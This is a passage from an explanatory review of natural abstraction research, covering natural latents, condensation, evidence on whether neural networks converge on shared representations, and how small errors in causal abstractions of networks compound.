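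The theorem is also of limited use for building a causal model, because it concerns what Alice and Bob observe, not what would happen if one of them intervened. Wentworth and Lorell draw their conditions as diagrams of arrows. Other researchers often use such diagrams to show cause and effect, but Wentworth and Lorell use them only to describe which variables are independent in a given distribution. Suppose two lamps are always on or off together. "On or off" is an exact natural latent, whether one switch controls both lamps or the second lamp has a sensor that copies the first. If Alice unscrews the first bulb while both lamps are on, the second lamp stays on if they share a switch and turns off if it has the sensor. The natural latent is the same in both cases, so Alice can't use it to predict which will happen.

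Experiments on neural networks raise the same difficulty. Replacing a network's representation of France with its representation of Japan, while leaving its other activations unchanged, can create a combination of activations that never occurs when the network reads ordinary text. An error that is small on ordinary text may be large for that combination.

### Hidden variables with some randomness

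Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker form of redundancy, in which *X₂* adds no information about the hidden variable once *X₁* is known, even if *X₁* doesn't fully determine that variable. They call variables that meet this condition stochastic natural latents, and those that meet the stricter one deterministic natural latents.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both happen over the same range of temperatures, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know it exactly. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent here. The deterministic one is whether the temperature is in that range, which anyone can tell from either the mirror or the skin.

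Wentworth and Lorell found that the stochastic version gave less satisfying guarantees of translation, with an awkward caveat on every result. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. This is easy to prove when the errors are zero, because one can strip out the random part, but very difficult when they are small. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. One step was supposed to increase the error by only a small multiple, but could increase it without limit. The September 2025 theorems don't depend on that proof, since they assume deterministic redundancy.

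Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. When they searched numerically through pairs of two-valued variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. For three-valued variables, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that if a stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error. He produced the proof with the help of large language models and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument. Commenters soon reported machine-checked proofs that lowered this factor to 698 and then 96, and one reported a proof that it can't be lower than 1.948.

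The size of this factor matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.8 bits. That guarantee is useless for two yes-or-no observations, because they share at most one bit and a constant latent already has an error of no more than that. A factor of 96 lowers the bound to about 0.1 bits, and a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.002.

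Another commenter had hoped for a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would have no more mediation error than the stochastic one and its redundancy error would grow by at most a fixed factor. A counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5 showed that this is false. It uses a message and a noisy copy of it, like the tenth message in Telephone. The stochastic latent is a card that shows the original message one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. The card explains slightly more of the relationship between the two messages than a constant does, with a redundancy error of only 0.0044 bits. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much can't be constant, and every non-constant one has a redundancy error of at least 0.44 bits, a hundred times more. Showing the message less often can make this ratio arbitrarily large. But the counterexample only works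 if no increase in mediation error is allowed, and allowing even a small fixed increase keeps the ratio bounded.

### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable common to all the observations, but many systems have some information that all their parts share and some that only a few share. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each write down whether it rained in their city and the result of a private coin flip. Anna and Ben, who live together, also write down whether their dog barked. If every answer is equally likely to be yes or no and the questions are unrelated, the three records have no exact natural latent. Rain is in all of them, but Anna's and Ben's records still share one bit about the dog once the rain is known. If the latent includes the dog, nobody can read it from Clara's record.

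Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows a separate hidden variable for each group of observations. Here rain would belong to all three people, the dog to Anna and Ben, and each coin flip to one person. The observations must be recoverable from the hidden variables that contribute to them. *Condensation*, a 2025 review of the theory, contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how best to encode information when all of it must be encoded. *Condensation and relevance* compares Eisenstat's arrangement to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a particular purpose.

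*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how the theory scores such an arrangement. The score for any group of observations is the sum of the entropies of all the hidden variables that contribute to it, counting only what each adds to the more widely shared ones. This sum can't be less than the entropy of the observations, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every group. Clara's record contains two bits, rain and her coin flip, and the arrangement above uses exactly two to reproduce it. A single hidden variable holding everything would reach the minimum for the three records together, which contain five bits, but it would also need all five bits to reproduce Clara's two.

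Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations agree if each hidden variable is compared together with the more widely shared ones above it. For example, instead of recording the barking directly, someone else might record whether exactly one of rain and barking occurred. That variable alone doesn't reveal whether the dog barked, but together with rain it does. When the condensations are imperfect, some information may end up in neighbouring variables, so Eisenstat's more general theorem compares a concept in one model with a somewhat larger set of variables in the other.

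*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that a natural latent with error *ε* always gives a condensation with error at most 2*ε*. A good condensation also yields natural latents, but in general recovering them may require all but one of the observations. They can be recovered from any single observation only if the group has almost no lower-level shared structure, such as the dog in Anna and Ben's house.

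Condensation also measures errors in bits, so it too can mishandle rare events. It wouldn't lose the factory's fault light, because the hidden variables must reproduce both records. But a model could store the morning's fault and the afternoon's fault as two unrelated private facts rather than as one thing, using only 0.011 more bits.

Eisenstat acknowledges that the theory covers few realistic examples so far. *Research directions in condensation* discusses a version that allows small errors and gives a close match between two agents' hidden variables, provided the variables belong to sufficiently different groups of observations. In his worked example, which he describes as rather artificial, each observation is the sum of rolls of several loaded dice. A picture of a tree is harder because the position of a branch is partly evidence about the shape of the whole tree, and the two scales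 may be too close to separate.

Eisenstat suggests testing the theory on a random walk and on the Ising model near its critical temperature, which have structure at every scale. One person could summarise a random walk by its position halfway through, then at a point within each half, and so on. Another might record the positions at different moments. These positions are the hidden variables, and the two sets wouldn't match one to one, but a few from the first set would determine each one in the second fairly well. He doesn't yet know whether that is the most agreement one can expect.

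## Whether different systems settle on the same summaries

The translation theorem gives conditions under which two minds can translate each other's summaries. Whether different minds form the same summaries is an empirical question. Neural networks are the easiest systems to check because researchers can record all their activations.

### Comparing two networks

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking whether the activations for those inputs relate to each other in similar ways. For example, if the activations for a dog and a wolf are close in one network, researchers check whether they are also close in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because a layer may have 768 numbers in one network and 4,096 in the other, and even if the widths match, nothing makes both networks store the same information in the same place.

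One common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of *n* inputs, researchers find the *k* other inputs with the most similar activations, first in network *A* and then in network *B*. If these sets of neighbours are *N_A*(*i*) and *N_B*(*i*) for input *i*, the score is the average over all inputs of

|*N_A*(*i*) ∩ *N_B*(*i*)| / *k*.

Suppose *k* is 3 and one input is a photograph of a dog. If its nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in *A*, and a wolf, a cat and a sofa in *B*, its overlap is 2/3. If every input had the same neighbours in *A* and *B*, the score would be 1. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The method also works between images and text. Researchers give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether photographs that are close together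 have captions that are close together.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours. For each network, it puts the similarity of every pair of inputs into a table and subtracts the row and column averages. It then measures how close the two tables are to being proportional. If one network exaggerates large distances, CKA can fall even though every input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

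### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known claim of convergence, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones did. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models also represented as similar.

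The highest overlap was 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours were shared. This is about sixteen times what chance would give, but far from complete overlap. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or reflected major unexplained differences.

They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also worked out an idealised case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* is

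log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. The logarithm is positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce. If photographs and captions both recorded every event without loss, these probabilities would be the same for both, so a vision model and a language model of this kind would learn the same similarities.

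Real photographs and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues doubted that words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions increased the alignment between language and vision models, as their account would predict.

### Recalibrating the evidence

A similarity score can rise without any increase in real agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways this can happen as networks grow. The CKA score of two unrelated networks increases with the ratio of their width to the number of test inputs, and this ratio was as high as 8 in the Wikipedia comparison. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers. A network with 24 layers and another with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, so some will match fairly well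 by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the best match each time. They took a score *τ* that shuffled data rarely exceeded and rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if *s* was below *τ*. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

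*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.50 and the highest chance score in any of its layers is 0.30. The corrected score is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. A larger model's best layer scores 0.60, but a different layer has a chance score of 0.50, so the corrected score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. The larger model looks less aligned after correction, although its best layer may have a low chance score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues corrected CKA at a fixed layer, the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction. Whether systems converge on distances is therefore still open.

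Neighbour overlap has a different weakness. In a collection of only 1,024 images, two models may share a photograph's neighbours because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images, and the proportion of neighbours shared by a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Overlap between models that used the same kind of input remained stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models can group the same items in different but sensible ways. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose in a vision model, and captions about the same make of car in a language model.

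The overlap did not collapse when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* along with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%. In a collection of a million images, that means 10,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category. Shi and colleagues argue that the overlap at ten neighbours falls at least partly because the ten nearest inputs are much closer in a larger collection. Both papers support the view that vision and language models agree well about broad categories and poorly about fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that alignment increases as language models improve, but levels off among recent ones.

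Researchers have looked for wider agreement without relying on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between inputs from the distances between them, and uses a tree of short links that joins all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test with *k* = 1.

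The choice of test can determine the result in advance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a claim of convergence means little unless it specifies which differences to ignore and which inputs to compare. For example, a test might count two networks as equivalent if some linear map turns the first network's activations into the second's. Such a map nearly always exists, even between unrelated networks, when the first network has at least as many activations as there are test inputs. The widest models in the Wikipedia comparison had about eight times as many activations as test inputs.

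*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what they are converging to.

### One task, many solutions

Two networks can do a task equally well with different representations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Suppose the input is two unrelated numbers, and the autoencoder multiplies each by a weight *u* to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that activation by a weight *v* to get the output. It reproduces a number perfectly whenever *uv* = 1, so weights of 1 and 1 work, as do 2 and 1/2.

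The starting weights determine which solution training reaches. If training adjusts the weights in very small steps, *u*² − *v*² keeps its starting value *c* throughout. Substituting *v* = 1/*u* gives

*u*² = [*c* + √(*c*² + 4)]/2.

Suppose *c* is zero for both numbers in run *A*, and in run *B* it is 1.5 for one number and −1.5 for the other. Run *A* ends with *u*² = 1 for both numbers, but run *B* ends with 2 and 1/2. In run *A*, the squared distances from the hidden activations for input (0, 0) to those for (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) are 1 and 1.44, so (1, 0) is closer. In run *B* they are 2 and 0.72, so (0, 1.2) is closer. Both runs reproduce every input perfectly, and more data would not remove the difference, because *c* was fixed before training began.

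Shi and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under their assumptions, two linear autoencoders with independent random starting weights will almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much data they train on. A small penalty on large weights removes the difference, since *u* = *v* is then the solution with the smallest penalty. Many real networks are trained with such a penalty, and several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions. The theorem shows that good performance alone doesn't guarantee matching representations, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary networks differ.

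Changing the training objective can also produce the Aristotelian pattern. In another simplified model, Shi and colleagues proved that two standard objectives lead to the same ordering of distances but different distances. For example, squared distances of 1 and 2 under one objective can become about 1.26 and 1.73 under the other. Every input keeps the same neighbours, but the CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

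The tools for finding representations add differences of their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when their random starting weights differ. This can happen even when the autoencoders are trained on activations from the same network, so it doesn't necessarily mean that different networks have different concepts. But a feature that appears with only one set of starting weights is a weak candidate for a natural abstraction.

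Networks may also represent their inputs similarly but use those representations differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their representations are similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and the similarity doesn't extend to the later computation that leads to an answer. It is also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. A causal model of one network might therefore have the right variables for another network but the wrong rules for combining them.

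The same study found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks with similar architectures can score high because they preserve much of the similarity among their inputs, so a high score alone doesn't show that two networks have learned the same concepts. The lower score after training doesn't show that they have learned different concepts either, since learned agreement may have replaced some of the agreement that came from the architecture.

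### Must similar behaviour mean similar structure?

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) approaches convergence mathematically. A transducer is a model of the world with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, gives the probabilities of the world's possible responses, and moves to a new state. One simple transducer has two states and outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while it receives the action "continue". The action "stay" keeps it in its current state for a step. A redundant version does the same with a cycle of four states. Merging each of the four states with the one two steps ahead gives the two-state version. A merger that preserves all the probabilities in this way is an example of a homomorphism.

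Earlier work had shown that transducers with the same behaviour don't always reduce to one simplest version. Two restricted types, predictive and linear transducers, do. In a predictive transducer, the current state, the action and the response together determine the next state. In a linear transducer, the state is a list of numbers that each step transforms by a matrix, and the numbers can be negative, unlike ordinary probabilities.

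Networks trained on slightly different data won't behave identically, so Cifuentes asked whether these results survive small differences. They don't for unrestricted transducers, because some simple behaviours have implementations that no approximate merger can relate. But if a linear transducer's behaviour is within a small distance *ε* of some target behaviour, and both have simplest versions of finite size, the transducer's simplest version maps onto the target's with an error of at most Γ*ε*, where Γ depends only on the target. Predictive transducers have a similar guarantee under a mild extra condition.

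This is encouraging for universality, but the size of Γ matters. A difference of 0.001 in behaviour allows an error of 0.01 in the structure if Γ is 10, but an error of 1 if Γ is 1,000. Cifuentes also shows that an approximate merger nearly preserves a transducer's predictions, but on a measure that gives exponentially less weight to later steps, and the objection from small details is largely about delayed mistakes. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, a mistake fifty steps ahead counts only about 0.5% as much as an immediate one.

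For the theory to apply to neural networks, they must also contain transducers of the right type. Experiments have found some predictive structure in networks' activations, but Cifuentes knows of none that has found a linear transducer. He suspects that networks would tend to contain the linear type, because their activations are lists of numbers that each layer multiplies by matrices.

### Different senses and goals

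Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that useful summaries depend on the observer. The colour camera and the black-and-white camera differed in what they could sense, but different goals can have the same effect. For example, two systems might see the same six-by-six grid of black and white squares in the same way, and both be able to change the squares' colours. The first earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the second for making a white border around a black centre. If neither has enough memory to treat all 36 squares separately, they have no reason to share the same summaries, and the first will probably learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half" while the second learns "border" and "centre".

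A small network shows how this could happen during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a linear network that sees red and blue squares and circles. The difference between its average activations for squares and for circles gives a direction for shape, which they measured once among the red figures and once among the blue. They proved that, after training, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

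(1 − √(*ν_x ν_y*)) / (1 + √(*ν_x ν_y*)),

where *ν_x* measures how far the inputs entangle shape with colour, and *ν_y* does the same for the outputs the network has to produce. If *ν_x* is 0.25 and the task keeps shape and colour separate, so that *ν_y* is zero, the cosine is 1 and the network has one direction for shape. If *ν_y* is 1, the cosine is only 1/3. Networks with the same inputs can therefore form a clean concept of shape or a muddled one, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues were explaining how training works, not arguing against universality, but their result makes the influence of goals precise.

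Defenders of the hypothesis reply that different senses don't always lead to different concepts. Some deafblind people, for example, learn to understand speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face. Defenders also argue that if both systems played on the same grid, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its behaviour. They accept that narrow systems may need only a few natural abstractions, and very general ones almost all. A system could avoid these abstractions by simulating every particle, but that would take an enormous amount of computation.

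The replies work better for general-purpose systems than for narrow ones, and they make the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always attribute different summaries to a difference in the systems' senses, memory, environment or goals. If systems must match in all of these respects, it is hardly surprising that their summaries converge. One proposed remedy is to measure how much summaries change as goals change. If small changes in goals caused only small changes in summaries, and only extremely contrived goals led to very different ones, the hypothesis would still be a substantial claim.

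### Shared human data

Today's networks may agree because vision models and language models both learn from what people chose to photograph and write about. The concept of a car could appear in both because people photograph and describe cars in consistent ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledged a related bias, which is that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning. This could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

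One reply is that narrow datasets are the problem, and that a system trained on satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else would be less likely to copy human habits. Critics answer that people also chose what those instruments would measure. But those choices don't determine everything in the data. People decide which cars to photograph, for example, but not how a car's wheels move in relation to its body. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations, which can include both physical regularities and human habits.

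The cause of the agreement may not matter much for interpreting a network trained on human data, since the network's concepts will be fairly familiar either way. It matters more for systems that learn mainly from their own experiments or from simulations. If shared data explains most of the agreement, evidence from today's language models gives little reason to expect such systems to use human concepts.

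### Differences that the comparisons miss

The measurements of convergence also do little to answer the objection from small details. Neighbour overlap ignores any difference too small to change which inputs are closest. Suppose a photograph's tenth and eleventh neighbours are at distances of 1.00 and 1.10. A second network could shift each distance by 0.04 in either direction without changing their order. If later layers magnified those shifts, the two networks could give different answers despite having perfect overlap. CKA would register such shifts, but it combines all pairs of inputs in one number, so a large difference on a few unusual inputs might barely affect it. As in the example of "blue", two networks can also share a concept and still differ in the activations that the concept doesn't account for.

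Networks can differ internally without differing in their outputs. In the autoencoder example, run *B* stretches one number and shrinks the other, and its output weights exactly undo both changes. Its hidden activations are therefore very different from run *A*'s, but its outputs are identical. Whether an internal difference matters depends on what the rest of the network does to it, which comparing representations doesn't measure.

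## How small errors grow when many representations are combined

The objection from small unmodelled details concerns what a network does with the activity that a summary leaves out. As an argument, it has five premises:

1. Every summary of a representation leaves out a small part of the network's activity.
2. A complex computation combines many representations over many steps.
3. The omitted parts do not cancel when the network combines them.
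4. The computation does not shrink them along the way.
5. The prediction that someone wants to make depends on the quantities they disturb.

The conclusion is that a causal model built from the summaries will make wrong predictions, even if each summary is very nearly right.

The first two premises are hard to deny for a large network. *Dmitry's koan*, an essay about how much an interpretation should explain, notes that even the best mathematical account of a network would leave approximation errors and noise. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq points out that researchers often assume they can recover each feature from the activations, and then take it for granted that the features add up to the activations. The second claim is an extra assumption, and taking it for granted hides such errors. Similarly, one can calculate a photograph's average brightness and colour from its pixels,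 but one can't recover the pixels from those averages.

Whether the other three premises hold depends on the system, and the argument fails if any of them is false. Averaging makes errors cancel, and a logic gate shrinks them. Training might favour networks that shrink them too. *Simple versus Short* shows that, in one particular setting, Bayesian learning's bias toward simple solutions includes a bias toward solutions that correct errors as they run.

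Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise about the size and number of the errors. For example, a thousand errors of a billionth each would do little damage if they simply add up.

### Measuring the error of a causal model

A causal abstraction is accurate if the result of changing a high-level variable correctly predicts the result of the matching change in the low-level system. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with El Niño, the occasional warming of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model contains the wind speed and sea surface temperature at many points on a grid, with the winds affecting the temperatures. The high-level model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and another for the overall temperature pattern. One value of the temperature variable corresponds roughly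 to El Niño. A function *τ* maps each low-level state to a high-level one.

A scientist has two ways to predict the effect of a change in the winds. She could run the detailed model with the new winds and then use *τ* to summarise the temperatures, or summarise the winds first and then run the high-level model. If both methods always give the same answer, the high-level model is an exact abstraction.

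Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, so they measure the gap between the two routes. Let *M_L* and *M_H* be the low-level and high-level models, *i* an intervention and *u* the outside influences on the system, with *i′* and *u′* as their high-level counterparts. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error *α* if

distance[*τ*(*M_L*(*u*, *i*)), *M_H*(*u′*, *i′*)] ≤ *α*

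for every allowed intervention and every setting of the outside influences. Some interventions have to be ruled out because they make no sense at the high level. In the ideal gas law, for instance, nobody can change the temperature of a fixed amount of gas while holding both its pressure and its volume constant.

The user chooses how to measure the distance. Someone who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of zero, so errors in it don't count. The fifth premise matters here because the same causal model can have a large error for one user and none for another.

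A worst-case standard is often too strict. One could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does that. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a version that assigns probabilities to the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention and averages the error using those probabilities. They also define the probability that the error reaches some size *β*, for people who care only about large errors.

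The same model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a causal model of a network predicts an output score perfectly on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and is off by 10 on the last. Its average error is 0.01 and its chance of a serious error is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 10. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) defines the overall error as the worst case over interventions, so the one failure would determine such a model's overall error.

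Interpretability researchers usually test causal models of networks with interchange interventions, such as swapping a network's representation of France for its representation of Japan, and report the percentage of swaps whose effect the causal model predicted. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, argue that this single figure leaves out too much, and use the swap results to separate the inputs a causal model explains well from those it explains badly. A causal model that predicts 90% of swaps might fail at random or on every question about islands, and in the second case a user can learn when not to trust it.

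*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as attempts to find a causal abstraction of a network. On this view, the activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is one source of the error *α*.

### Simplifying in stages

A researcher might replace a network's activations with features, merge similar features into groups, and then draw a diagram with only a few steps. Ideally, a small error at each stage would mean a small error overall.

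Beckers and colleagues found that the possible size of the error depends on whether someone approximates a model before or after summarising it. If a high-level model is exact and someone then alters its predictions by at most *α*, the final error is at most *α*. The error can be larger if the approximation comes first, as when a physicist assumes that molecules collide without friction and then replaces their kinetic energy with a temperature. An error of *α* in the detailed model can then become *kα* in the summary, where *k* is the largest factor by which summarising magnifies a difference between the true detailed state and the approximate one. Averaging usually keeps *k* small, but rounding can make it very large. For example, 0.4995 and 0.5005 differ by 0.001 but round to 0 and 1, so rounding magnifies the difference by a factor of 1,000.

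In 2021, Rischel and Weichwald showed in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* that the choice of error measure also matters. Their example is a room with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, and a temperature scale from 1 to 100. One simplification ignores the second air conditioner's effect, and a further simplification ignores the first's as well. When someone sets both machines to 100, the KL divergence between the models' predictions is 0.22 nats for the first simplification and 0.39 nats for the second. But the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52 nats, about two and a half times the sum of those two figures.

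The discrepancy arises because KL divergence weights each error by the probability of the affected outcomes under the more detailed model. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1. The first simplification makes high temperatures rarer, so when the second all but rules them out, the result diverges only slightly from the intermediate model but much more from the original. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which the divergence at each stage is arbitrarily small but the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

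Rischel and Weichwald solve this problem by using the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of two models, draws a sample from it and shows the sample to a friend. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much information the sample gives the friend about the coin toss, and the distance is its square root. They proved that, with this distance, the overall error of successive simplifications is at most the sum of the individual errors. In the example, the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37.

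They proved the same for successive steps of a single computation. If a causal model's version of each step is within *d* of the real step for every possible input to that step, its error after fifty steps is at most 50*d*. This is less of an answer to the objection than it seems, because the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores how close two values are. If an activation is exactly 1.000 and the causal model puts it at exactly 1.001, a single sample is enough to tell them apart, so the distance is already at its maximum and later steps can't increase it.

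The guarantee doesn't hold for a measure that counts 1.000 and 1.001 as close. Rischel and Weichwald illustrate this with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A step that moves two values from one unit apart to two units apart doubles the error. The guarantee returns if every step is a "short map", which never increases the distance between two inputs. So for errors in the size of activations, the result holds only if no step amplifies them.

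### Errors that grow with depth

The gain of a step is the factor by which it multiplies an error already present in its input. Suppose that each step has a gain of at most *g*, and that the causal model introduces a new error of at most *d* at every step. If *Eₙ* is the error after *n* steps, then

*Eₙ* ≤ *gEₙ₋₁* + *d*.

The error is at most *d* after one step, *gd* + *d* after two, and *g²d* + *gd* + *d* after three. These terms form a geometric series, so

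*Eₙ* ≤ *d*(1 + *g* + … + *gⁿ⁻¹*) = *d*(*gⁿ* − 1)/(*g* − 1),

or simply *nd* if *g* is 1. With a new error of 0.01 at each step, the limits are:

| Gain per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With a gain of 0.9, the error never exceeds *d*/(1 − *g*), or 0.1, however long the computation runs. With a gain of 1.1, it grows exponentially, as in a chaotic system. A gain of 1.01 limits the error to 0.64 after fifty steps, about an eighteenth of the limit for a gain of 1.1.

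The gain also determines which summaries are worth improving. With fifty steps and a gain of 1.1, an error of 0.01 in the first step can grow to 1.07, over a hundred times the last step's contribution. With a gain of 0.9, the first step's error shrinks to 0.00006, and only the last few dozen steps matter. When the gain is above 1, making every summary more precise can require a large reduction in each error. To keep the limit at 0.1 after fifty steps with a gain of 1.1, a researcher would need to reduce each new error from 0.01 to less than 0.00009.

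These figures are upper limits because the formula allows for every error pushing in the same direction. The actual error can be much smaller. If the gain is 1 and the errors have random, independent signs, fifty errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

The formula also allows for the error to lie, at every step, in the direction that step stretches most. Consider a step that takes two numbers, doubles the first, halves the second and then swaps them. An error in the first number doubles and moves to second place. The next step halves it and moves it back, returning it to its original size. Each step has a largest gain of 2, so the formula allows the error to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over fifty steps, although its size after those steps is actually unchanged.

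### Errors that grow with width

A single step can also produce a large error by adding up many small ones. Each number in a network's next layer depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the current layer, and that sum may have thousands of terms. Suppose a causal model leaves out 10,000 terms, each of size 0.001. If they all have the same sign, the model's total is off by 10. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically off by 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. As with averages, slight correlations weaken the cancellation, and a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of omitted terms raises the typical error to about 1.0.

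The air pressure in a room is less affected by this problem because it is an average. Dividing the aligned total of 10 by 10,000 gives an error of only 0.001. A network doesn't necessarily divide its sums this way, although small weights can have a similar effect.

Errors that look random can still add up if the next layer's weights follow the same pattern. Suppose 10,000 omitted activations are each +0.001 or −0.001, in a pattern that no statistical test can distinguish from coin flips. If the next layer multiplies them by weights of +1 and −1 in the same pattern, every product is +0.001 and the total is 10. GPS receivers use this effect to detect satellite signals that are weaker than the background noise when they reach the ground. The receiver multiplies the incoming data by a copy of the satellite's pattern of pluses and minuses and adds up the results, so the signal accumulates while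 the noise mostly cancels.

Training can give a network weights that match the omitted pattern whenever that pattern helps with the task. A researcher who examined only the error term would find 10,000 tiny, patternless numbers and expect them to total about 0.1. She would also have to examine the weights that act on these numbers to know whether they cancel out.

### Small errors that change the answer

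A threshold can turn a small numerical error into a different answer. Suppose a network is asked which currency a traveller needs in Lyon. It gives "euros" a score of 5.02 and "francs" a score of 5.00, and answers with the higher one. A causal model of the network whose estimate of the difference is off by 0.03 can predict "francs" instead. The detail missing from the causal model could be a faint trace of a date earlier in the text, since France used francs until 2002.

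An error can reverse an answer only if it is larger than the margin between the scores. If the margins are spread evenly from −10 to 10, an error of 0.1 can reverse at most 1% of the answers, while the error of 10 from the aligned terms could reverse any of them.

Long computations can contain many such choices. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a causal model predicts each choice correctly 99% of the time when it has the correct text so far, and its mistakes are independent. It will then predict 100 choices in a row correctly only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. After the first mistake, the predicted text and the real text may differ in meaning, or they may make the same point in different words. A difference in wording wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the language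 model will agree to a request.

Thresholds also limit the methods for finding abstractions. *Computing Natural Abstractions*, an early attempt to calculate natural abstractions from a model of the world, starts with a linear approximation, which should work for any system with smooth dynamics. A system with a threshold is not smooth, because a small error has no effect unless it pushes a value across the threshold, and then the effect can be of any size.

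Thresholds can also count against the objection. A logic gate removes small variations in voltage because its input is normally far from the threshold. If a network's signals are similarly far from its thresholds on most inputs, the thresholds will erase most of the errors that reach them.

### When errors add instead of multiplying

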